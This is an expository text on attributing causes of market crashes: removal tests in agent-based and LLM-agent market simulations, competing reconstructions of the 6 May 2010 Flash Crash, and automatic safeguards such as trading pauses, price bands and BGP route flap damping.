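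Results for whole classes of traders also vary between models. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), high-frequency traders raised volatility and played a fundamental role in flash crashes because they widened the spread and tended to sell at the same time. When they cancelled orders more often, crashes became more common but shorter, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the tester measures frequency or duration. Novotny, however, reports that in an earlier version of the order-book model, market makers that withdrew together left fewer orders in the book but could not start a crisis by themselves.

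Adding a seller to the simulated market shows that the seller can crash it. To find how much the other traders amplified the fall, the tester must also run the same sale with those traders replaced by ones that do not react to it, much as Wang and Saxena did in their runs without language-model agents. A simulator can reproduce a real market's overall statistics even when its agents follow very different rules from the real traders, so a tester who relies on removing simulated agents may attribute a real crash to the wrong ones.

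### Predictions that resemble removal tests

In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, 88 of 500 simulated runs ended in a crash (a rate of 0.176). The paper estimates that reducing leverage would lower the rate to 0.136, while reducing directional pressure, the imbalance between buying and selling, would lower it only to 0.174. Because nobody reran the simulation with less leverage, these estimates suggest but do not confirm that leverage amplified the crashes.

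The estimates come from a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a crash from measurements taken beforehand. The researchers lowered one measurement at a time by one standard deviation, but never below the median for runs that did not crash, and recalculated the probability. They describe the results as local sensitivity calculations and limit their causal claims to the simulator.

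Two features of the data weaken even those claims. The measure of leverage is the speed of the price multiplied by its acceleration and divided by volatility. Lowering it means that the price was moving less violently before the crash, which is little evidence of how much anyone had borrowed. The regression also includes a measure of order-book imbalance calculated from the same order flow as directional pressure. Lowering directional pressure while keeping imbalance constant could therefore have almost no effect on the prediction, even if pressure mattered a great deal. Directional pressure alone distinguished crashes from other runs well, with an AUC of 0.94.

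The simulator's market makers withdraw when volatility passes a threshold, and the paper calls this withdrawal the main amplification channel. The researchers could have tested that claim directly by repeating all 500 runs with market makers that never withdraw and counting the crashes.

### Tracing an effect through other agents

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed version of the removal test, drawn from research on responsibility. The method starts from how an outcome would have differed if one agent had acted differently. It splits that difference into a part that passes through other agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment, then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part among those agents. In a market, only the part of a fall that passes through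 other agents' selling is amplification.

Research on failures in systems of language-model agents uses a similar idea. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the paper's tests, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 percent. These methods infer from the log what would have happened, so their errors are not evidence against tests that rerun the system. The definition can also miss mistakes when a failure is overdetermined. If two agents each make a mistake that would be fatal on its own, correcting only one still leaves a failure, so neither mistake qualifies as decisive.

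### How the remaining agents adapt

The other agents respond to a removal during the run, and the measured effect includes those responses. If M is removed, for instance, another market maker may take over some of its trades. But in most simulations the agents keep the same rules, whereas real firms would notice the wider spread and might post more offers over the following weeks. A simulation with fixed rules can help explain a past crash, but it may overstate the lasting effect of banning M.

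The timing of the removal also matters. If A is missing from the start of the day, the other agents will have different holdings and a different price history by the time the shock arrives. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) compares simulated markets with different mixes of language models and counts those earlier differences as part of the effect, because each mix was in place from the start of the run. That is reasonable for choosing which models to allow, but to find what amplified one particular event, the tester should save the state of the market just before the shock and remove the agent at that point. The tester must also decide what to do with the agent's standing offers, since cancelling them all at once would be a second shock.

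Language models can also adapt their strategy to the agents around them, as Gemini 3 Flash did among Qwen3-14B agents. Removing some agents could therefore change how the rest behave, and the tester would need further runs to separate that indirect effect from the effect of the removed agents' trades.

### Runs that cannot be repeated exactly

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and the simulator's seed may not control that choice. In the first study in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, the seeds fixed the starting conditions and the order in which agents acted, but not the models' answers, so two runs with the same seed could differ even before the event under study. The paper therefore treats its paired results as differences between matched set-ups that still include some random noise. A second study also fixed and recorded the sampling settings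 and a seed for each model call.

Using the same random seeds does not keep the two runs aligned after the removal takes effect. A different price changes an agent's prompt, and a small change in a prompt can produce a very different answer. Some of the difference will be a reaction to the new price and some will be chance. A single pair of runs can't separate the two, but the chance part tends to average out over many pairs.

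The tester can measure the noise by running the same simulation twice without removing anyone. Suppose the difference between the two runs' falls has a standard deviation of 3. To detect an effect of 1 with a standard error of a third, the tester needs about 81 pairs, assuming that the removal does not add variation. Reusing a model's stored answer whenever the same prompt recurs would reduce the noise, because the two runs would stay identical until the removal changed something an agent saw. The tester should collect new answers for each pair, or every pair will repeat the same random choices.

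Operators who investigate a real incident face the same problem. If an operator reruns the incident without agent A and the cascade does not recur, A may have been essential, or the cascade may have been unlikely even with A present. The operator also needs to rerun the incident several times with A to see how often the cascade recurs.

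## Competing reconstructions of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, the E-mini, the futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index, fell by 5.1 percent. Over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4 percent, returning to roughly where it had started, so by the reversal test almost the whole fall was unwarranted. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, write that no fundamental news could explain the fall and recovery. Investigators still disagree about what caused the fall, and they cannot rerun the afternoon without one of its participants to find out.

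Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up three kinds of cause. A trigger is the event that starts a fall, and an amplifier is a reaction that makes the fall larger. A background condition, such as a shortage of offers to buy, affects how strongly the market responds to a trigger.

### The sequence of events

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions expressed no view on its conclusions. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, quote the report at length. Most of the times below come from those quotations, and the rest from Aldrich and colleagues.

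| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Prices fall for much of the day, volatility is high and offers to buy become scarce |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| About 2:42 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:44:27 | The E-mini's price no longer matches that of SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the total at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
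| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

Some stocks traded at absurd prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

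In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner attributes the nervousness earlier in the day largely to worsening economic news from Europe. Some of the decline before 2:32 p.m. may therefore have been justified, and the reversal is not evidence against this.

### A sale that followed trading volume

The fund company already owned shares and was selling futures to protect against a fall in their value. The 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the staff account, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause.

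Limiting a sale to a small share of trading volume normally protects the seller. According to a statement quoted by Benefits Canada, traders generally treat high volume as a sign of good liquidity, so they expect a sale limited in this way to move the price less. On 6 May, high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Volume rose even though few of these buyers intended to keep what they bought. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a resulting loop in which the first sales raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

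The strength of this loop depends on how much trading each sale provokes. Suppose that B contracts would trade each minute without the program, and that each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading, including the sale itself. The program's sales then follow

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + k × this minute's sales)

The loop gain is 0.09k, where k is the number of times each contract trades within the minute. With no resales, the gain is only 0.09. If each contract is resold five times, the gain is 0.54, which more than doubles total volume. Runaway growth requires k to exceed 11, or more than ten resales of each contract.

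The published figures are not enough to determine k. Kirilenko and colleagues, in a 2014 version of their paper, attribute trading volume of about 14 times the 75,000-contract program to the responses of all the different traders. But if a program sells no more than 9 percent of total volume, that volume must be at least 11 times the program's sales, even if the program provokes no trading. The ratio of 14 therefore follows largely from the program's rule.

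It is also unclear whether the program kept pace with its target. The brokerage Themis Trading, which blames the crash on rapid resale by high-frequency traders, infers from the staff's figures that 424,000 contracts traded in about four minutes from 2:41. At its target of nine percent of volume, the program would have sold about 38,000 contracts in those minutes, more than it sold in the whole period from 2:32 to 2:45. Either the program had fallen well behind its target, so extra volume no longer controlled its speed, or the 424,000 figure includes each trade twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller.

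The staff's explanation implies that the market would have absorbed the same 75,000 contracts if the fund company had sold them more slowly. This is plausible because the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using methods that took account of price and time, and no crash followed. However, the market was calmer on that earlier day.

### Objections from the seller's side

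The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, defended the seller's orders as legitimate hedging. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the market's mood was already evident before the orders arrived, and that they made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while they were being carried out. Press reports identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

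The small percentages are a weak defence because most E-mini volume comes from traders who buy and soon sell again. Comparing the sale with total volume therefore understates the effect of a seller who does not buy back. A more useful comparison is with the number of contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied. The program sold nearly six times that many in 13 minutes.

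Other critics questioned whether the program had caused the fall at all. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the staff's conclusion. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never submitted marketable orders, which trade at once by accepting a standing offer. If so, the program only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers, and other traders must have used up the standing offers to buy.

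Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the seller's trading records and, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the sell orders were limit orders, which name a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. Market orders trade against existing bids, so this finding contradicts Nanex's claim that the program only posted offers. Even a program that only posted offers could have held the price down by selling to buyers who would otherwise have had to pay more.

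### Who sold and who bought

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. The records cover more than 15,000 accounts but contain only completed trades, so they do not show offers that traders cancelled.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" classified accounts by how much they traded and what they held. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day net position had to average no more than 5 percent of its trading volume, and its holdings had to stay nearly level during the day. The 16 most active intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Accounts whose net purchases or sales for a day came to at least 15 percent of their trading were fundamental buyers or sellers. That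 name describes their positions and does not mean that they knew the fundamental value. Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts in a day were small traders, who together made up less than 1 percent of the volume. All remaining accounts were opportunistic traders, some of whom probably traded on price differences between markets.

The 2014 version gives the number of contracts that these classes traded while the price was falling.

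| Class | Bought | Sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers | 78,359 | 28,694 | +49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | 221,236 | 189,790 | +31,446 |

Fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, almost exactly the number that the program sold in the same 13 minutes. If the program had sold nothing and every other trade had stayed the same, the two classes would have nearly balanced.

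This is good evidence that the program's sales were large enough to matter, but subtracting them does not show what would have happened without the program. The price might have fallen less, which would have attracted fewer buyers and perhaps provoked fewer sellers. Other fundamental sellers made more than 60 percent of that class's gross sales, and the table does not show how many of them were reacting to the fall.

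### Why unchanged behaviour can amplify a fall

Kirilenko and colleagues then asked whether the high-frequency traders had behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they related the change in the traders' combined holdings to the price change in that second and in each of the previous 20:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢΔpₜ₋ᵢ + error, for i from 0 to 20

- y is the number of contracts the traders hold, and Δy is its change from one second to the next.
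- Δp is the change in price, in ticks of 0.25 index points.
- βᵢ is the number of contracts they buy for each tick that the price rose i seconds earlier.
- δ measures how quickly they bring their holdings back towards zero.
- α is a constant, and φ measures how far the latest change in holdings continues.

Every coefficient in the model could take a different value while the price was falling. The market makers' trading pattern changed during the fall, but for high-frequency traders only one of the differences in the price coefficients was statistically significant, and a joint test found little evidence of a change.

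The loop gain depends on the market's response as well as on the traders' rules, so this result does not show that high-frequency traders were harmless. According to the 2014 version, on the three ordinary days high-frequency traders sold a net total of about 34 contracts in the four seconds after a one-tick fall. Around 500 contracts usually stood at the best price. Selling 34 uses up 7 percent of them, which gives a loop gain of roughly 0.07. If only 50 contracts stood at each price, the same selling would give a gain of 0.7, and with 30 contracts the gain would exceed one.

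This calculation is rough because it treats a correlation as a response and ignores both other traders and the high-frequency traders' habit of reversing their trades after 10 to 20 seconds. But it shows how a rule that is nearly harmless in a deep market can amplify a fall in a thin one. A detector that looks only for agents departing from their usual behaviour would miss this amplification. It would also need to measure how far a given order moves the price.

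The 2014 version puts more emphasis on amplification. According to its abstract, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In its example, offers to buy only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. High-frequency traders sell all 100, then immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If selling continues, they buy the contracts back at the lower price and make $1,250 in total. The price would probably have fallen anyway, but their trading makes it fall a few milliseconds sooner, and slower market makers lose money on offers they had no time to cancel. The market makers protect themselves by holding less, so the next burst of selling meets fewer offers to buy.

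The trading records fit this description. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of all sales that accepted a standing offer to buy, but they made 55 percent of the last 100 contract sales before a price fall. In the 14 seconds before the pause on 6 May, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts.

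The 2017 version keeps the evidence of trading just ahead of price changes, but concludes that intermediaries would hold only a limited number of contracts and that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern. The two versions are compatible, since one examines whether the traders changed their behaviour and the other examines how that behaviour affected the price. Neither measures how much smaller the fall would have been without high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they could not estimate the cost to market makers directly because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

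"Unchanged" also describes only one relationship. Over the whole of 6 May, high-frequency traders accounted for 39 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before a price fall, down from 55 percent. Opportunistic traders, some of whom were probably fast too, made up much of the difference. A test on 13 minutes of unusually noisy data can easily miss a real change.

### Broken links between markets

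The E-mini and SPY both follow the S&P 500, so their prices normally move together. If the E-mini becomes cheaper relative to SPY, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY or the underlying shares, which closes the gap. As prices fell, this trade brought buyers to the E-mini and spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues think that many of the opportunistic traders' purchases were of this kind.

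Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the crash followed a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Once arbitrageurs stop trading, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers in that market, and the price there has to fall further to attract them. On this view, the same sale would have lowered the price much less if arbitrage had continued.

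The order of events partly supports Menkveld and Yueshen's account. They estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the E-mini reached its lowest price. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first differed between trading venues were also the first to crash. But the E-mini had been falling steeply for about two minutes by 2:44:27, so the breakdown more likely amplified the crash than triggered it. A general loss of buyers could also have caused both the price gaps and the crashes in the same stocks. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

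Aldrich and colleagues examined the links at a finer scale, using a record of every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini's order book. The changes were timed to the millisecond, but the traders were not identified. Until the pause, orders for SPY on Nasdaq responded to changes in the E-mini's price within 7 or 8 milliseconds. The response then disappeared and returned only at about 2:55. So the arbitrage failed while SPY traders were still reacting to E-mini prices.

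Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs ran out of capacity, though they could not see any firm's limits. In a normal market the price goes up and down, so an arbitrageur can soon reverse each trade. During a long one-way fall, it keeps buying E-minis and selling shares until it reaches its risk limits or runs out of the money it must deposit to keep trading. This would explain why the gap between E-mini and share prices was widest after 2:46:30, when closing it should have been most profitable.

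### A faulty price feed

Aldrich and colleagues also found that some of the published SPY prices were out of date. Trades made outside the exchanges accounted for about 18 percent of SPY volume that day. From 2:42:45, some of these trades appeared in the public price feed late and without a label, so the reported price jumped back and forth between the current price and an older, higher one. The delay grew to 90 seconds by 2:46:18. Regulations then required the firms to mark the trades as late, and the confusion ended.

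On 6 May there were 878 quarter-second intervals in which the highest and lowest reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. None of the other 33 days in the sample had more than one. Programs that noticed the conflicting prices might sensibly have withdrawn their offers. The market turned upward only when the late reports briefly stopped, about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed.

Frantic trading could also explain the close timing, if it made the firms fall behind with their reports. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary. Testing it would require knowing which price feeds the trading programs used and what they did when prices differed. An operator of an automated agent system could record both in advance.

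### VPIN and order imbalance as a warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed a measure that they believed had given warning of the crash. VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, measures how one-sided trading has become. The analyst divides trading into n buckets, each containing the same number of contracts, V, and calculates

VPIN = Σ |sold − bought| / (nV)

Here "sold" is the number of contracts in a bucket that sellers initiated, and "bought" is the number that buyers initiated. VPIN is 0 if each side initiates half of the contracts in every bucket, and 0.6 if sellers initiate 800 of every 1,000. Because the buckets hold equal volume, the measure updates more often when trading is busy.

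One-sided trading is dangerous for market makers because the traders on the busy side may know something the market makers do not. Market makers who keep losing to better-informed traders may withdraw. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the result for 6 May as abnormal levels of this "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed that result in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their analysis, VPIN peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of volatility. They attributed most of its apparent success to a mechanical connection with trading intensity. They also found that the results depended on how the analyst classifies trades as purchases or sales. Easley and colleagues rejected the criticism in a published rejoinder.

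VPIN can follow price changes mechanically because of how it classifies trades. In a 2012 version, Easley and colleagues infer the share of buying from the price change over a short interval. If the price falls by one standard deviation, the normal distribution formula counts 16 percent of the volume as buying and 84 percent as selling, an imbalance of 0.68. A large price change therefore raises VPIN regardless of who initiated the trades. To show that VPIN adds predictive information, an analyst must compare it with a forecast that already uses current volume and volatility.

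Even a reliable VPIN could not distinguish runaway feedback from a warranted response, because it measures how one-sided trading is, not why. Trading is also very one-sided when a court rules against a company and investors rush to sell its shares. At best, VPIN would indicate that market makers may soon withdraw, a condition that allows amplification.

### The dispute over Sarao's part

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Large offers to sell can make other traders expect the price to fall and lower their own prices.

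Aldrich and colleagues describe allegations that Sarao's program kept large offers to sell several price levels away from the market. On 6 May these orders allegedly put pressure worth $170 million to over $200 million on the price, almost equalled all the offers to buy, and for a time made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's usually move prices. They compared the imbalance in the order book with the price change over the next five seconds on 34 days. A typical set of Sarao's orders, 600 contracts at each of four price levels, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Even if his orders had produced the estimated effect in every five-second interval from 2:32 to 2:45, they would have lowered the price by only about 2 basis points in total, whereas the E-mini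 fell by about 500. Without 6 May in the sample, the estimated effect was not statistically significant.

These figures make it unlikely that the orders had a large direct effect. They are weaker evidence about a market with hardly any offers to buy, because the estimate averages over mostly ordinary conditions. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a program that monitored distant imbalances and withdrew in response.

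The government also alleged that Sarao had distorted prices on at least 12 days, only one of which had a crash. His orders were therefore not enough to cause a crash on their own, and he had little reason to expect one on 6 May. But they could still have contributed to the crash that day if market conditions were bad.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had spoofed the market, which Aldrich and colleagues had never contested, but not how much of the fall he caused.

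### Trigger, amplifier and background condition compared

The table sorts the accounts by the three kinds of cause. Several of them do not use these terms, so some placements are interpretations.

| Account | Trigger | Amplifier | Background condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC and SEC staff | The sale of 75,000 contracts | Rapid resale, which raised volume and sped up the program | High volatility and few offers to buy |
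| Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017 | The same sale | Price cuts needed to attract buyers once intermediaries reached their limits | Intermediaries' small capacity to hold contracts |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, 2014 | The same sale | High-frequency traders taking the last offers before each fall | Market makers' reduced holdings |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The same sale | The breakdown of arbitrage | Trading divided among many markets |
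| Aldrich and colleagues | The same sale | Fast traders selling into the fall, and possibly withdrawals because of the faulty feed | An unsettled market |
| Easley and colleagues | None in particular | Market makers withdrawing | Hours of one-sided trading |
| The case against Sarao | None in particular | Traders reacting to false offers | An order book tilted towards selling |

Some claims conflict directly. Menkveld and Yueshen disagree with Nanex about whether the program used marketable orders, and their evidence is better because they had the seller's records. Analysts also disagree about whether VPIN peaked before or after the crash, and the answer depends on how they classify trades. The claim that Sarao's orders contributed materially to the crash conflicts with the tiny effect that Aldrich and colleagues estimated, at least if his orders had the same effect on 6 May as on other days.

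Most of the other disagreements are about emphasis. A large sale could have started the steep fall in a market that was already short of buyers, fast traders could have deepened it without changing how they traded, and arbitrage could have failed a minute before the low. The trading records fit this combination well, but they make it hard to classify 6 May as either an outside shock or pure feedback, because one investor's sale pushed the price down directly and the reactions to it pushed it down further.

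The size of each contribution is much less certain. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini had similar price movements, heavy trading and a record number of messages, but no crash. The comparison suggests that a stressful day alone is not enough to cause a crash. Because the two days differed in more than one way, it cannot identify what else was needed. Their simplified simulation, in which extra selling makes crashes more frequent, shows only that the proposed mechanism can work.

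Testing whether the sale was necessary would require rerunning the same afternoon many times, with and without it, and counting the crashes. The same applies to the high-frequency traders, Sarao's orders and the faulty feed. Removing one factor at a time might not be enough. If other investors' selling would have emptied the order book a few minutes later, removing the sale would only have delayed the crash.

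## Safeguards in use in markets and computer networks

On 6 May 2010 an automatic safeguard interrupted the fall while the large sale was still under way. Records of such safeguards give some idea of what simple rules catch and what they stop by mistake.

### Five seconds without trading

Many traders leave stop-loss orders with an exchange. These orders turn into sales if the price falls to a stated level. When the price reaches one group of these orders, the sales can push it down to the next group. Suppose that each price level has stop-loss orders for 400 contracts and offers to buy 500. A fall of one level triggers enough sales to use up 80 percent of the offers at the next level, so the loop gain is 0.8. If the offers to buy shrink to 300, the gain is 1.33 and the fall sustains itself.

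The CME designed its Stop Logic safeguard to stop this kind of cascade. According to the futures industry association FIA, it pauses trading for five seconds, during which traders can submit new orders for the exchange to match with the waiting stop-loss orders. In the example, enough new buy orders would bring the gain back below one.

On 6 May the E-mini started to recover soon after the pause. CME Group (2010) claims that the pause ultimately led to the rally, though it has an interest in saying so. Slides from the SEC (2010) also put the start of the rebound at the pause, but this timing doesn't show that the pause caused it.

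FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. If it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by then, it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Direct pressure from the sale therefore cannot by itself explain why the price fell before the pause and rose afterward, and other traders' behavior must have changed.

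As the reversal test showed, the recovery is also evidence against lasting bad news, but it does not prove that the pause helped. The safeguard acts after an extreme price change, when buyers may be about to return anyway. The late SPY price reports also stopped briefly at about the same time. The spread soon returned to normal, but FIA notes that the order book held far fewer offers than before, so the pause did not restore the market's depth.

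Suppose half of the price falls that trigger a trading pause would reverse within minutes without one. A single recovery after a pause would then be weak evidence that the pause worked, while five in a row would have only a 3 percent chance if pauses had no effect. An exchange could get stronger evidence by skipping some pauses at random, but it would risk letting a crash continue.

An advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee also warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event. Trading programs can recalculate their prices in that time, but people need longer to read news such as a court ruling.

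### Price bands for individual shares

The pause in the E-mini did not protect individual shares such as Accenture, which hit one cent a few minutes later. In June 2010 the SEC approved a pilot program of trading halts for single stocks. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the limit up-limit down rule, which the agency approved on 31 May 2012.

The rule prevents trades outside a band around a reference price, which is normally the average trade price over the previous five minutes:

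lower limit = reference price × (1 − p)

upper limit = reference price × (1 + p)

For most large companies' shares, p is 5 percent during most of the day. In 2015 it was 10 percent for the first 15 minutes of trading. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading for five minutes and then reopens with an auction.

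In the earlier news-only case, where a court ruling lowers a share's value from 100 to 90, the rule blocks trades below 95. Sellers wait, the exchange halts trading, and the auction can then set a price near 90, so the rule delays the warranted fall by about five minutes. The rule responds to the reactions-only fall in the same way, but there the halt gives buyers time to notice that nothing has happened to the company. The rule does not identify the cause of a fall, but the short halt limits the harm from a false alarm.

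The rule can also miss a slower cascade, because the reference price falls with the market. A share that falls by 1 percent per minute stays within its band, yet drops from 100 to about 90 in ten minutes.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

On Monday, 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after falls around the world and fears of a slowdown in China. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SPY was already more than 5 percent below Friday's close before regular trading began at 9:30 a.m. The E-mini had fallen 5 percent, the most its limit allowed. A price at its limit shows only that the market would fall at least that far, so traders had lost one guide to where shares should open.

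The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts and 327 affected exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, like SPY. Some of the halts were probably in ordinary shares, because an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* attributes about 85 percent of the day's halts to exchange-traded funds. On these figures, trading in each affected product halted more than three times on average.

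A fund's value is easier to estimate than a company's, because anyone can add up the prices of the shares it holds. Markets Media quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that some products appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. Arbitrageurs normally correct such a discount by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds. A trading halt in the fund prevents the purchase, while halts in the shares prevent the sale and make the fund's value harder to calculate.

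Faulty reference prices added to the problem because they could cause the safeguard to block a justified rise. If a security had no trades in its opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and sell as the reference price. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth 95, and it opens with an offer to buy at 60 and an offer to sell at 96. The reference price is then 78, and a 10 percent band allows trades only between 70.20 and 85.80. A buyer willing to pay 94 cannot trade at that price, even though it is close to the value of the holdings.

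According to the SEC, the exchanges' analysis found that these midpoints often gave a skewed reference price, and that most halts occurred in securities without an opening-auction trade. Those securities may also have been the hardest to price, so the pattern does not show how many halts the midpoints caused. In July 2016, a rule change replaced the midpoint with the previous closing price. In the example, the band would run from 90 to 110 and include the correct price. But if overnight news had lowered the fund's value to 85, the new band would block the warranted fall.

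### Selling before a halt

A halt can also create feedback before it begins. An investor who must sell within the next few minutes has a reason to hurry when the price nears the limit that triggers the halt. Each hurried sale brings the halt closer and gives other investors the same reason. Economists call this the magnet effect. It should be stronger for a halt that lasts the rest of the day than for one that lasts five minutes.

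China's stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week. A 5 percent fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January, the index reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of reopening from the first pause. A rush to sell before the market closed could explain this, but so could continuing bad news, and one market's experience is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A stronger test would compare the amount of selling after equal falls from the reference price, on days with and without a nearby limit.

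### A penalty for internet routes that change often

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach and by which path. In the early 1990s, one line that kept failing and recovering could trigger a stream of updates to all the core routers. According to RIPE, a forum for network operators, overloaded routers failed to process other updates or dropped traffic, which caused further instability and could make routers crash repeatedly.

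Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to break this loop. A router that uses it temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) states that the method should reduce the load on routers and prevent lasting oscillations without delaying "generally well behaved routes". Avoiding false alarms was therefore a design goal from the start.

Each router keeps a penalty for every route it learns from a neighbor. In the default settings of Cisco, a router manufacturer, the penalty rises by 1,000 when the neighbor withdraws the route and by 500 when the path changes. It halves every 15 minutes, so after t minutes without further changes

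penalty = earlier penalty × 2^(−t/15)

The router stops using a route when its penalty passes 2,000 and uses it again when the penalty falls to 750, or after an hour at most. Suppose a neighbor withdraws a route three times, two minutes apart, and restores it in between. The penalty reaches 1,000, then 1,912, then 2,743, and the router ignores the route for the next 28 minutes.

This penalty has the same form as the triggered part of the rate in a Hawkes process with exponential decay. But the router uses it only to measure recent activity, which cannot show whether a faulty line or other routers' reactions caused the changes.

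*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) shows how a single link failure can cause several route updates. In one example, routers 1 to 5 all connect to one another, and only router 1 has a link to the destination. Another router, X, connects only to router 5. When the link fails, router 1 withdraws its route once. Router 5 has also received routes through routers 2, 3 and 4, and cannot detect that they all depend on the failed link. It announces three of these useless paths to X, one after another, before it withdraws the route.

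X receives four updates in about a minute, which add up to a penalty of 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500, minus a little decay. The penalty takes about 26 minutes to fall to 750. If the link recovers after two minutes, X will ignore a working route for most of that time, even though the link failed only once. The routers multiplied the updates, but their reactions died out and they settled on the correct result, that the destination was unreachable.

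Mao and colleagues then simulated one failure followed by one repair. In the five-router network, damping suppressed the route somewhere in every run. In larger networks of the same kind, the delay after the repair could reach an hour, versus less than 30 seconds without damping. In a network copied from a fragment of the real internet, damping suppressed the route in 11 of 50 runs. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, cite measurements in which one withdrawal produced 41 updates a few networks away.

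### Using the direction of changes

Mao and colleagues proposed a better test, selective damping. After a failure, a router moves from its preferred path to worse and worse ones, whereas a faulty line makes it switch back and forth. Routers therefore signal to their neighbors whether each new path is better or worse than the last, and a route's penalty normally rises only when the direction reverses. In the simulations, this removed the false alarms in every network tested and needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a truly unstable route.

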